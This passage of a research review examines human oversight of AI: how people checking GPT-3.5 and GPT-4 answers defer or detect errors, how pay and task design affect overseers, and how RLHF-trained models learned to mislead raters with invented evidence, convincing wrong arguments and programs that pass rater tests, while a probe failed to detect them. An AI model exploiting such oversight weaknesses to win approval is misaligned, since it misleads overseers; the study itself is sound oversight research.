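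On MMLU, help from the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% and their accuracy from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underestimating themselves to overestimating themselves. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong. A specialist who rechecked only the other 16 answers would have found about 6 of the 22 mistakes. Calibration improved on QuALITY, where people working without the model had been much too unsure of themselves.

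The interface revealed the correct answer after each question, which made the task easier than real oversight because participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The effect was probably small, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the assisted questions. Bowman and colleagues list this feedback among their reasons for not relying on the method with more capable systems. They also saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident, because the participants knew too little to check them.

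### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

Participants credited the gains to how they questioned the model. On MMLU, they said they learned to trust its facts and distrust its long chains of reasoning. They also said they asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to look for inconsistencies. If so, this would be real oversight, because someone who can question a model this way can find errors in subjects they don't know.

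In the 2026 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues use the transcripts to suggest a less impressive explanation, that participants often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In the 399 MMLU conversations, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those who ended with a wrong one. Participants were most accurate when they sent none. Those who reset the conversation at least once were less likely to be right, although participants had praised resetting as a tactic. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.61 and 5.80.

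A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could account for the participants' score of 75%. If people either know an answer or guess among four options, a score of 57% means that they know about 43% of the answers. Someone who answers those questions and accepts the model's direct answers to the other 57%, which are right 57% of the time, would score about 76%. The close match is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, and participants often got better answers out of the model than it gave when asked directly. But people could score 75% without catching any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

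The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if everyone cross-examined the model skilfully. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy likely contributed.

Whatever its share of the credit, the strategy gets worse as models improve. Compared with accepting everything, it gains:

share of questions answered personally × (the person's accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them)

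With the figures above, and assuming that people are always right when they think they know, the gain is 43% × (100% − 57%), or about 18 points. If the person is instead right on 95% of those questions and a better model is right on 98%, the strategy loses about a point. In a subject where the person knows nothing, the strategy is to defer to the AI on every question. Whenever the person defers, the verdict copies the AI's answer, so a developer who collects such verdicts learns nothing about the errors the person couldn't have found alone.

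The pattern is common in other research on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments. People and AI working together usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

On QuALITY, by contrast, participants sent about 4.5 messages whether they ended up right or wrong, and the replication showed no significant difference either. Participants had never seen the stories, so they could answer few questions without help. But they could check what the model told them. They asked for a quotation that contained the answer and looked for it in the story, or searched for a distinctive word the model had used, such as "Jupiter". The rise from 49% to 77% is therefore better evidence of checking than the gain on MMLU, although these participants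 lacked only time, not subject knowledge.

### Questioning the AI without knowing the subject

To see what happens when people know very little, Recchia and colleagues ran the chat experiment mentioned earlier. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person got four questions with two options, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The AI was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, and when the researchers put the questions to it directly, it got exactly three of each person's four right. Participants gave a first estimate, questioned the model for as long as they liked without using the web, and then gave a final one. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Half of the participants also began by reading two arguments that GPT-3.5 had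 written, one for each option. (The researchers also told half about a possible bonus, which made no significant difference.)

Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time, and only 60% of the time when they said they were doing more than guessing. Relying on their own knowledge would therefore have been a poor strategy with a model that was right 75% of the time. After talking to it, those who had read no arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the score of either the model or the other group.

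Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (38%) gave the right answer to it. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations to find out how. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat, so the participant had no error to catch. Another 12 people seemed to have chosen the right answer by a misclick, learned nothing useful, already known the answer or broken the rules by looking it up. The remaining 40, about one in five of all participants, caught the error by making the model contradict itself or by piecing together what it told them.

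Participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers, compared with 38% of its wrong ones. Those rates give a d′, a measure of how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.6. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, accepting all of them gives 75% accuracy, and even the best cut-off at that sensitivity gives only about 75.3%. Participants could therefore have improved their accuracy by deferring more often, but they could barely have exceeded the model's own score.

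The two arguments made participants less willing to follow the model. Starting from even odds, the average participant who had read them would have moved to about 74% confidence in the model's answer, compared with 83% for someone who hadn't. The arguments did not hold people back significantly more when the model was wrong than when it was right, which looks like a change of cut-off. However, in an analysis that was not planned in advance, participants who had read the arguments were right more often on the questions that the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the others, which would mean higher sensitivity. The experiment was too small to settle which it was. These participants also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because the model was right on three questions in four and their extra doubt was misplaced on those.

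### Twenty minutes of research

GPT-3.5 was the participants' only source in the chat experiment, and they spent little time with it. The second experiment, with the 106 freelancers, added the twenty minutes of web research and barred other AI systems. Recchia and colleagues also tested whether research questions would help. For half of the freelancers, GPT-4's answer came with six questions that GPT-4 had written for checking it, each marked high, medium or low priority. In one Lojban problem, participants chose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word. In the top two research questions, GPT-4 told the participant to look up the exact meanings of the two words.

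Freelancers who had the research questions scored 73% and those who did not scored 74%, both slightly below GPT-4's 75%. The difference between the groups was not significant. Scores varied little from person to person, so having the questions is unlikely to have raised scores by more than a percentage point or two.

The freelancers worked in two waves. In the first, they scored 72% with the help and 74% without it, so the help looked harmful. In the second, they scored 75% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Between the waves, the researchers added the $15 bonus for each correct answer, told people they could take longer than twenty minutes (though few did), and stopped asking those who finished early to spend the remaining time checking claims in the AI's answer. Any of these changes, or the smaller number of people in the second wave, could explain why the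 apparent harm disappeared.

Much of the help was poor. Subject experts looked at the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, without seeing the priority labels, and judged which ones would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They approved only 28 of the 72 (39%), including 10 of 18 in surgery and 4 of 18 in Lojban. Every problem had at least one useful question, but a freelancer had no good way to recognise it. GPT-4 was looking for weak points in an answer it had just got wrong, and the experts approved only 55% of the questions it had marked as high priority.

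The help also failed to make people more sceptical of wrong answers. After their research, freelancers with the research questions had moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as those without them, but less far towards its right ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have led people to follow the list mechanically instead of thinking about the answer.

The most worrying result is that people in both groups became, on average, more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking for evidence online, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they learned something from the research, but wrong answers are the ones an overseer is there to catch. One participant explained a mistaken verdict by writing that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

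### Missing knowledge or confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues attribute this rise in confidence to confirmation bias, but missing knowledge might produce some of it too. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and twenty minutes of research turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. (These last two rates are invented.) An unbiased overseer who finds no contradiction should go from 75% confidence to 82%, and one who finds a contradiction should drop to 43%. So it is reasonable to become more confident in a wrong answer after a search that finds nothing against it.

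Averaged over all the wrong answers, however, this overseer's confidence should fall from 75% to 66%, because research contradicts wrong answers more often than right ones. If the research were useless, the average should stay at 75%. People who know how reliable their research is can't, on average, become more confident in wrong answers by doing it, however little they know about the subject. The freelancers did become more confident in wrong answers, so failing to find the contradiction cannot be the whole explanation. They must also have treated the research as stronger support than it was.

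Confirmation bias could lead people to make that mistake, or they might overestimate how much a beginner's search can turn up. Someone who has never done legal research could believe that twenty minutes online would reveal a wrong answer. That person also lacks knowledge, but of how to research the law rather than of the law itself.

Participants' comments show other ways to reach a wrong verdict. One found the exceptions to the hearsay rule, which the layperson in the cyclist's case had missed, but wrongly decided that several applied. Another understood only parts of a legal question and leaned towards the AI because it was right "more often than not". When people have so little sensitivity to whether the AI is right, leaning towards it is close to the most accurate policy and hardly a bias.

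Recchia and colleagues had ten more people answer the questions using web research alone, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, nearly the same as the 74% scored by people who had both. If the research and GPT-4 had made unrelated mistakes, someone who combined them well could have reached about 80%, by the same reasoning that gave 82% for an overseer comparing two answers side by side. Perhaps seeing GPT-4's answer first skewed people's research through confirmation bias. Or perhaps the web researchers got the same questions wrong as GPT-4, which would make missing knowledge the main problem. We can't tell which explanation is right from this group, because the researchers did not assign people to it at random and, with only ten people, its true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

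An experiment could separate them by having some people do their research before they see the AI's answer and others afterwards. The freelancers all did theirs afterwards. The order may matter. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that people working with an AI do worse when it presents its answer and reasons before they have tried the problem themselves. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants noticed this too, and asked the model for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, so that a false answer would not sway them.

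Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough in practice. If overseers must decide whether a system is telling the truth when it claims to share its developer's goals, they already know its answer. They may also believe that the system is usually right, or work for a company that hopes it is. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy", because the overseer is influenced as if a consultant had argued the case, and they recommend testing whether oversight methods still work when it occurs.

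Scores also varied far more among the ten people without AI help than among the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers probably pulled weaker researchers up towards its own score of 75%, and may have pulled stronger ones down. If so, a developer might gain more from finding good researchers than from giving AI answers to average ones.

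Recchia and colleagues tried to pass the best participants' skill on to AI systems, with little success. They trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 72 records of how the top two researched their answers, but it did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. In the chat experiment, they had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new problems. The best imitation raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The participant it copied had held unusually long conversations with the model, and the researchers think the extra length mainly gave GPT-3.5 more steps in which to correct itself.

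### How far the results reach

Recchia and colleagues claim little beyond the set-ups they tested. Their protocols were simple, and they did not try multi-turn debate. All the questions had two options and a settled answer, whereas much real work has neither. They also expect less confirmation bias where the work is easier to judge, such as when the judges are experts. Participants' commitment varied, and at least one freelancer handed the task to somebody else.

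Both models date from 2023, and later models may make different kinds of mistakes. The 40 people who caught GPT-3.5's errors through questioning mostly did so because it contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this tactic would probably fail with a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. When they published these results, they knew of no public test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

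## Experiments that pay overseers or change the effort of checking

Some of the people who approved wrong answers in those experiments may not have tried hard enough. If so, paying them for good verdicts or making the answers easier to check should help. But pay can improve a verdict only if the overseer learns something about the answer by spending more time on it. What an experiment on pay can show therefore depends on what people were paid for, how much they were paid, and whether they could have found the answer by trying harder.

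### Bonuses for accuracy

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States for *Bias in the Loop*, later published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with one figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make on this task. They scored only the last seven tables, on which four of the figures were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have scored 43%. Participants scored about 67%.

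Every participant earned £1.95. Just before the task, half of them learned that the most accurate 10% would each receive another £0.75. The offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy, or to how many wrong figures people accepted or right ones they rejected. The incentive was weak, since a participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and also suggest that people were already doing their best.

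The pattern of mistakes supports the idea that many participants had little to gain from trying harder. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. Anyone can find such mistakes by looking at the table again, and a bonus might have raised the 82% a little. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules on what to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of people accepted a correct figure in a table from the company BlackBerry, because recognising it as correct required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity, which a bonus couldn't have taught them.

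A much larger bonus had a similar result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by the language model Gemini. The study mainly tested which kinds of AI help make people better at this, but an appendix repeats three of the experiments with a bonus. Participants who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate. The results cover the 280 sentences on which the study's AI fact-checker was least confident, where it was right only about 60% of the time.

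The bonus probably made people try harder, since they took longer, but it had little effect on accuracy. People who worked without AI help scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who saw the web searches and evidence that the AI had collected scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Higher scores were possible on these sentences, because raters from the same pool later reached 74% without help after more practice. Practice seems to have helped more than the bonus, although the raters in the later round were not all the same people.

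The rule for earning the bonus may explain part of this. Someone who is right on two sentences in three has a 35% chance of reaching 80% accuracy if they stop after six ratings, but only about a 5% chance after 36, roughly the average number of ratings in the main experiments. The rule therefore gave such a person a reason to rate fewer sentences, but not necessarily to judge each one better.

The bonus seemed to help on harder sentences when people worked without AI help. Their accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong, which were also harder for people, rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. They had not seen the AI's verdicts, so the gain did not come from resisting bad advice. The overall scores imply that their accuracy on the other sentences slipped from about 71% to about 70%. The gain on the harder sentences was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons, so it needs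 to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The bonus did not reduce over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' experiment, although Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found that higher stakes did. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, people who saw its verdict and reasoning did much worse than people who worked alone. Their odds of a right verdict were a little under half as high without the bonus and about a third as high with it. The gap widened because the people working alone improved with the bonus and those who saw the AI's verdict did not.

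The bonus also appeared to shrink the benefit of help. Seeing the AI's evidence added six points to accuracy without the bonus and 3.5 points with it, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. In theory, pay and help should reinforce each other when the overseer can learn nothing alone. But anyone can search the web for a fact about strawberries or algae, so a well-paid rater may do some of the searching that the AI would otherwise have done. This remains a guess, because the difference between the two gains is small and Jain and colleagues ran the paid experiments with AI help a week after the others.

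In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, offering a £6 bonus on top of £18.16 had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. Participants would earn the bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their way of questioning it, regardless of anyone's verdicts. The best imitation fell a tenth of a point short. The result provides little evidence about paying for accuracy, because participants could not see which habits of questioning would help an imitator and so had no obvious way to try harder.

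### The cost of rejecting an answer

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. To reject a figure, half of the participants only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones, as they would if they needed to be more certain that a figure was wrong before rejecting it.

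Their accuracy was nevertheless slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that also accounted for who the participants were and how long they took. If accuracy did rise, needless rejections must have fallen by more than missed errors grew. One plausible reason is that people who have to supply the right value look for it, and some find that it is the number already on the screen. If so, the requirement helps prevent hasty objections, but it is a poor choice when a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection. Beck and colleagues suggest that the people who flag errors should not be the ones who fix them.

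Typing a number takes a few seconds, but rejecting a legal memo or a piece of software may lead to days of work, so the same pressure to approve is probably much stronger there. An overseer who approves something only to avoid that work can look credulous, so a tendency to accept is not by itself evidence of trust in the AI.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation also predicted their performance, and did so better than age, sex or ethnicity. The study measured these attitudes with six survey questions, which 1,230 of the participants answered a week before the task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. The study did not randomly assign scepticism, so some other trait that goes with it could account for the difference.

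The sceptics' advantage may also depend on how often the supposed AI was wrong. Four of its seven scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious overseers. If an overseer with a d′ of 1 became more suspicious and lowered the cut-off from 1 to 0.5, accuracy would rise by about four points with Beck and colleagues' mix of right and wrong figures. It would fall by about 13 points if only 5% of the figures were wrong. A company that hired sceptics because of this experiment could therefore end up with less accurate overseers, though they would still catch more errors.

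The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but both groups judged the remaining seven equally well. Beck and colleagues think this may be because people arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table separately.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

A bonus for accuracy pays the same whether the overseer works out the right answer or copies it from the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that this encourages over-reliance even among perfectly rational people. In their model, an overseer sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem personally. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and solving the problem costs effort. The overseer does best to accept whenever

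AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the overseer would pay a penny to avoid the effort. The last term is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. Larger rewards or penalties shrink the term, but it is zero only if the overseer would pay nothing to avoid the effort.

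Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus for people who choose to solve the problem and get it right. It changes the condition to

AI's chance ≥ own chance + (bonus × own chance − cost of effort) ÷ (reward + penalty)

The last term is zero when the bonus equals the cost of effort divided by the person's own chance of success, which is 1.25 pence in the example. A bigger bonus favours solving the problem too strongly. If the reward and the bonus are both 3 pence, accepting an answer that is certainly right earns 3 pence. Solving the problem with an 80% chance of success earns 4.8 pence on average, or 3.8 pence after subtracting a penny for effort, so the overseer does better by never accepting the AI's answer, however good the AI is.

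In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The task needs no special knowledge, and people who look harder at a photograph have a better chance of recognising what it shows. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A "static" group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen the category themselves. A "dynamic" group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen the category themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payment was £1.80 in all three groups.

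The experiment used equal numbers of three kinds of photograph, grouped by whether people or the AI had done better on them in earlier data. For each kind, the table gives accuracy and the share of photographs on which participants accepted the AI's answer.

| Photographs on which | Accuracy: no bonus | Static | Dynamic | Accepted: no bonus | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI do equally well | 61% | 60% | 60% | 49% | 18% | 32% |
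| The AI does better | 81% | 84% | 87% | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| People do better | 50% | 48% | 57% | 22% | 15% | 13% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the number of answers people accepted. Overall accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the static one and 65.3% with the dynamic one. The dynamic bonus helped most on the photographs people are better at, where it added about seven points. Holstein and colleagues conclude that a bonus has to target the cases where human judgement adds most.

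In the middle row of the table, people became more accurate on the AI's best photographs even though they accepted its answer less often. Many of them probably read the AI's answer, chose to solve the problem themselves, and then entered the same answer to collect the bonus. Participants gave the AI's answer after choosing to decide for themselves at a rate of 45% in the static group, 32% in the dynamic group and 17% without a bonus, and some said they did it for the money. Some of those matches must be honest agreement, but a developer who collected these verdicts as independent human judgements would often be collecting the AI's own answers.

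The accuracy gains are also less certain than Holstein and colleagues report. They give a t-statistic of 5.04 for the overall gain from the dynamic bonus, where about 2 is usually enough for significance. But they estimate the gain at 0.09 standard deviations, which would ordinarily give a t-statistic of about 0.5 with 60 people in each group. Their test gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, and it may have treated those weights as extra participants. Even the seven-point gain would have a t-statistic of only about 1.4 by the ordinary calculation. The fall in accepted answers is large enough to be significant either way.

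The dynamic bonus also slowed people down. People in that group reported a heavier mental load and got through 23.6 photographs on average, compared with 25.4 without a bonus. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The slower pace may still be worthwhile if mistakes are serious.

The model is less useful than it first seems for overseers who lack knowledge, because its effort term matters only if the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Recchia and colleagues' participants began with 55% accuracy on questions that GPT-3.5 got right 75% of the time. On most of those questions, deferring was the better choice even if effort were not a factor, so a bonus for deciding alone would have encouraged people to give less accurate answers.

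### When errors are rare

Overseers of a good AI system see few mistakes, and people are bad at finding rare things. As the target of a search becomes rarer, people miss a larger share of the targets and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and researchers have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect in people who label images for training AI. Their task is to say whether a photograph of a white blood cell shows a blast, a cancerous cell. The researchers first reanalysed results from students who had some practice and knew what share of each batch were blasts. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51% of the blasts.

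Taking a majority vote can make this problem worse. The vote of seven students was usually better than one student's judgement, but it missed even more blasts in the batches with 10% blasts. If each person has a chance p of recognising a blast, independently of the others, a majority of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. If p is 40%, for example, a majority of three recognises the blast only 35% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

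The researchers then ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. In each contest, one third of the images had known answers, and participants learned whether they were right after labeling each of these. The other two thirds had no feedback. Blasts made up 20% of the images without feedback and either 20% or 50% of those with feedback, depending on the participant. The 290 participants competed for the same prizes in every condition, from $30 for first place to $1 for twelfth, so the experiment cannot show how the money affected their performance.

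When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, individuals missed 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal cells. When half of the feedback images were blasts and the images to be judged were unchanged, individuals missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two kinds of mistake much closer to balance.

Signal detection theory suggests that the misses were a reasonable policy. Those error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. If 20% of cells are blasts and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the most accurate cut-off at that sensitivity misses about 56% of the blasts and raises false alarms on about 5% of the normal cells. So participants were already more willing to call a cell a blast than accuracy alone would justify. Some of them gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and Epping and colleagues adjusted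 each person's probabilities to fit the known answers, using

adjusted log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

with α and β fitted separately for each person. After the adjustment, individuals missed about 60% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the normal cells, close to what the theory predicts. Epping and colleagues describe this as making the prevalence effect more extreme, which is true, but it also made individuals' answers about as accurate as their eyes allowed.

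The policy is wrong only because missing a cancerous cell is worse than a false alarm. When 20% of the images are blasts, the neutral cut-off is best if a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm. The neutral cut-off is also the most accurate one when half of the images are blasts, so balanced feedback has roughly the same effect as telling people that a miss counts four times as much. Balanced feedback also changed what the prizes rewarded, because only the feedback images counted towards the leaderboard. A participant who always answered "no" would have scored 80% on the 20% mix and 50% on the balanced one.

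Adjusting the group's verdict worked better than adjusting each person's. The researchers averaged the adjusted probabilities of nine people and then applied the same formula again to the averages. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the group missed about 9% of the blasts and raised false alarms on about 3% of the normal cells. Nine people who answered yes or no under the same conditions together missed 28%. Averaging removes much of the individual noise, and the second adjustment corrects a bias that the nine people share. But this method needs known answers on similar cases, which an overseer of a more capable AI may not have.

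AI systems trained on the labels also picked up the bias. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no verdicts missed 24% of the blasts in new images, compared with 28% missed in its training labels. A developer who trains a system on approvals from people who rarely see errors could pass on their bias in the same way.

Rarity seems to make people miss more targets only if they have some information about how rare the targets are. Wolfe, in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people on a similar app judge whether skin lesions were moles or melanomas. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when these were rare. Without it, the effect disappeared and may have reversed. The students in the earlier experiment had no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them the proportions. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*,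 medical professionals also showed the effect, though less strongly than novices. The formula for the best cut-off predicts this difference because it divides the term for rarity by d′, so people who can tell targets from non-targets more clearly have less reason to rely on how common the targets are.

### What the money changed

Across these experiments, incentives and small changes to the task affected how long people took, which button they pressed and how readily they rejected an answer. There is much less evidence that these changes made anyone better at telling right work from wrong. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters, on the harder sentences, and the dynamic group in the photograph experiment may be exceptions, but neither result is secure.

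When errors are rare and overseers struggle to tell good work from bad, a company that pays them for accuracy is paying them to approve almost everything. Scoring them on a set with many more errors would lead them to reject more, but mostly by lowering their threshold for rejecting work, so they would also reject more good work. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a separate set with the true mix of cases, since scores on the balanced set would be misleading.

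In theory, pay is most promising when an overseer doesn't know the subject but could learn enough of it in the time available, though this is also the hardest case. None of these experiments isolates it. In the emissions task, people either could already see the mistake or lacked an idea they were unlikely to pick up in a few more minutes, and judging the photographs required no knowledge. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment comes closest, because it paid $15 for each correct answer and its law questions rewarded research, but it introduced the payment together with other changes. A cleaner test would assign the bonus at random, pay enough for each correct verdict to justify an hour of reading, and report missed errors and needless rejections separately.

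## Experiments with AI systems trained to win approval

In the experiments on pay, the AI made the same mistakes whatever the overseers did. But in RLHF, the overseers' judgments affect which mistakes the AI keeps making.

Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then use it to score far more answers than anyone could read. If raters tend to approve legal answers that cite a case, the reward model learns that pattern along with whatever it learns about the law. The AI then gets a higher score for citing a case, whether or not the case exists.

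Training can raise approval in more than one way, because

approval rate = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

The layperson in the first table of this report accepts 87% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so an AI that is right 75% of the time gets 80% approval. To reach 85%, the AI could become right about 93% of the time, or it could stay as accurate and make its wrong answers convincing enough that the layperson accepts 80% of them. Training produces whichever change is easier to learn. Each extra point of accuracy raises approval by 0.27 points, because the layperson accepts right answers 27 points more often than wrong ones. If the layperson could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, greater accuracy would not raise approval.

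### Reading and programming against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on an AI's work before and after RLHF to test whether the training made it mislead them. RLHF trains the AI only on the reward model's score, so the AI will mislead people only if work that wrongly earns a high score also fools them.

One task was QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used, but with two options per question instead of four. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose an option and argued for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems, for which a code-writing model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

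Wen and colleagues trained two reading models. One learned from a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate judgements that people had earlier made, without a time limit, of arguments about such stories. The other learned from a general reward model, trained to imitate preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The two-test reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

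The raters were 35 readers and 10 programmers. The readers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. The researchers had trained 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped the careless ones, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Readers, for example, got $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

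Neither model became noticeably more accurate at its task, but raters approved more of its work.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False acceptance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

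Wen and colleagues report that false acceptance rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%. The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

If the number of right answers stayed the same, raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 after the training and no more right ones. For every 100 reading answers, they approved about 8 more wrong ones and 1 more right one with the general reward, and about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones with the task-specific reward. These figures come from the table. The increase in wrong answers approved is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in wrong verdicts. The increase in right answers approved is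 half of what remains after subtracting the rise in wrong verdicts from the rise in approval. Raters who had become more lenient would have approved more right answers too, so the training mainly made it harder for them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters got worse at judging the work, including 90% of the programmers, though with only ten programmers that result was barely significant.

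### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the trained model's included statistics that raters found authoritative. The trained model also picked real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked the story. Its arguments were more consistent too, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

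The trained model's programs often passed every test a rater tried. One that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it was clearly laid out, so its error was easy to find. The trained model's programs tended to have fewer named parts and more tangled logic, which made raters rely on their own tests. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

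Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, their probe did little better than guessing. Probes may be good at finding a switch between two modes of behaviour, and a model may lack one if its output has gradually become more plausible.

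Rewarding the models for correct answers instead of approval worked better, though it requires an answer key. Accuracy rose, and false acceptance rose much less than it did with approval training. On the reading task, the explanations became unconvincing and left raters unsure, because the reward did not depend on them.

### How much depends on the set-up

The raters on the reading task lacked time more than knowledge. They were fluent readers, the questions were about a story, and the correct answers came from other people who had no time limit. With an hour per question, the raters could have checked every quotation and would probably have caught most of the invented evidence. The programmers had more relevant skill and could run the code, but they also became much worse at spotting errors. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, so their results cannot show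 how much extra time or skill would have helped.

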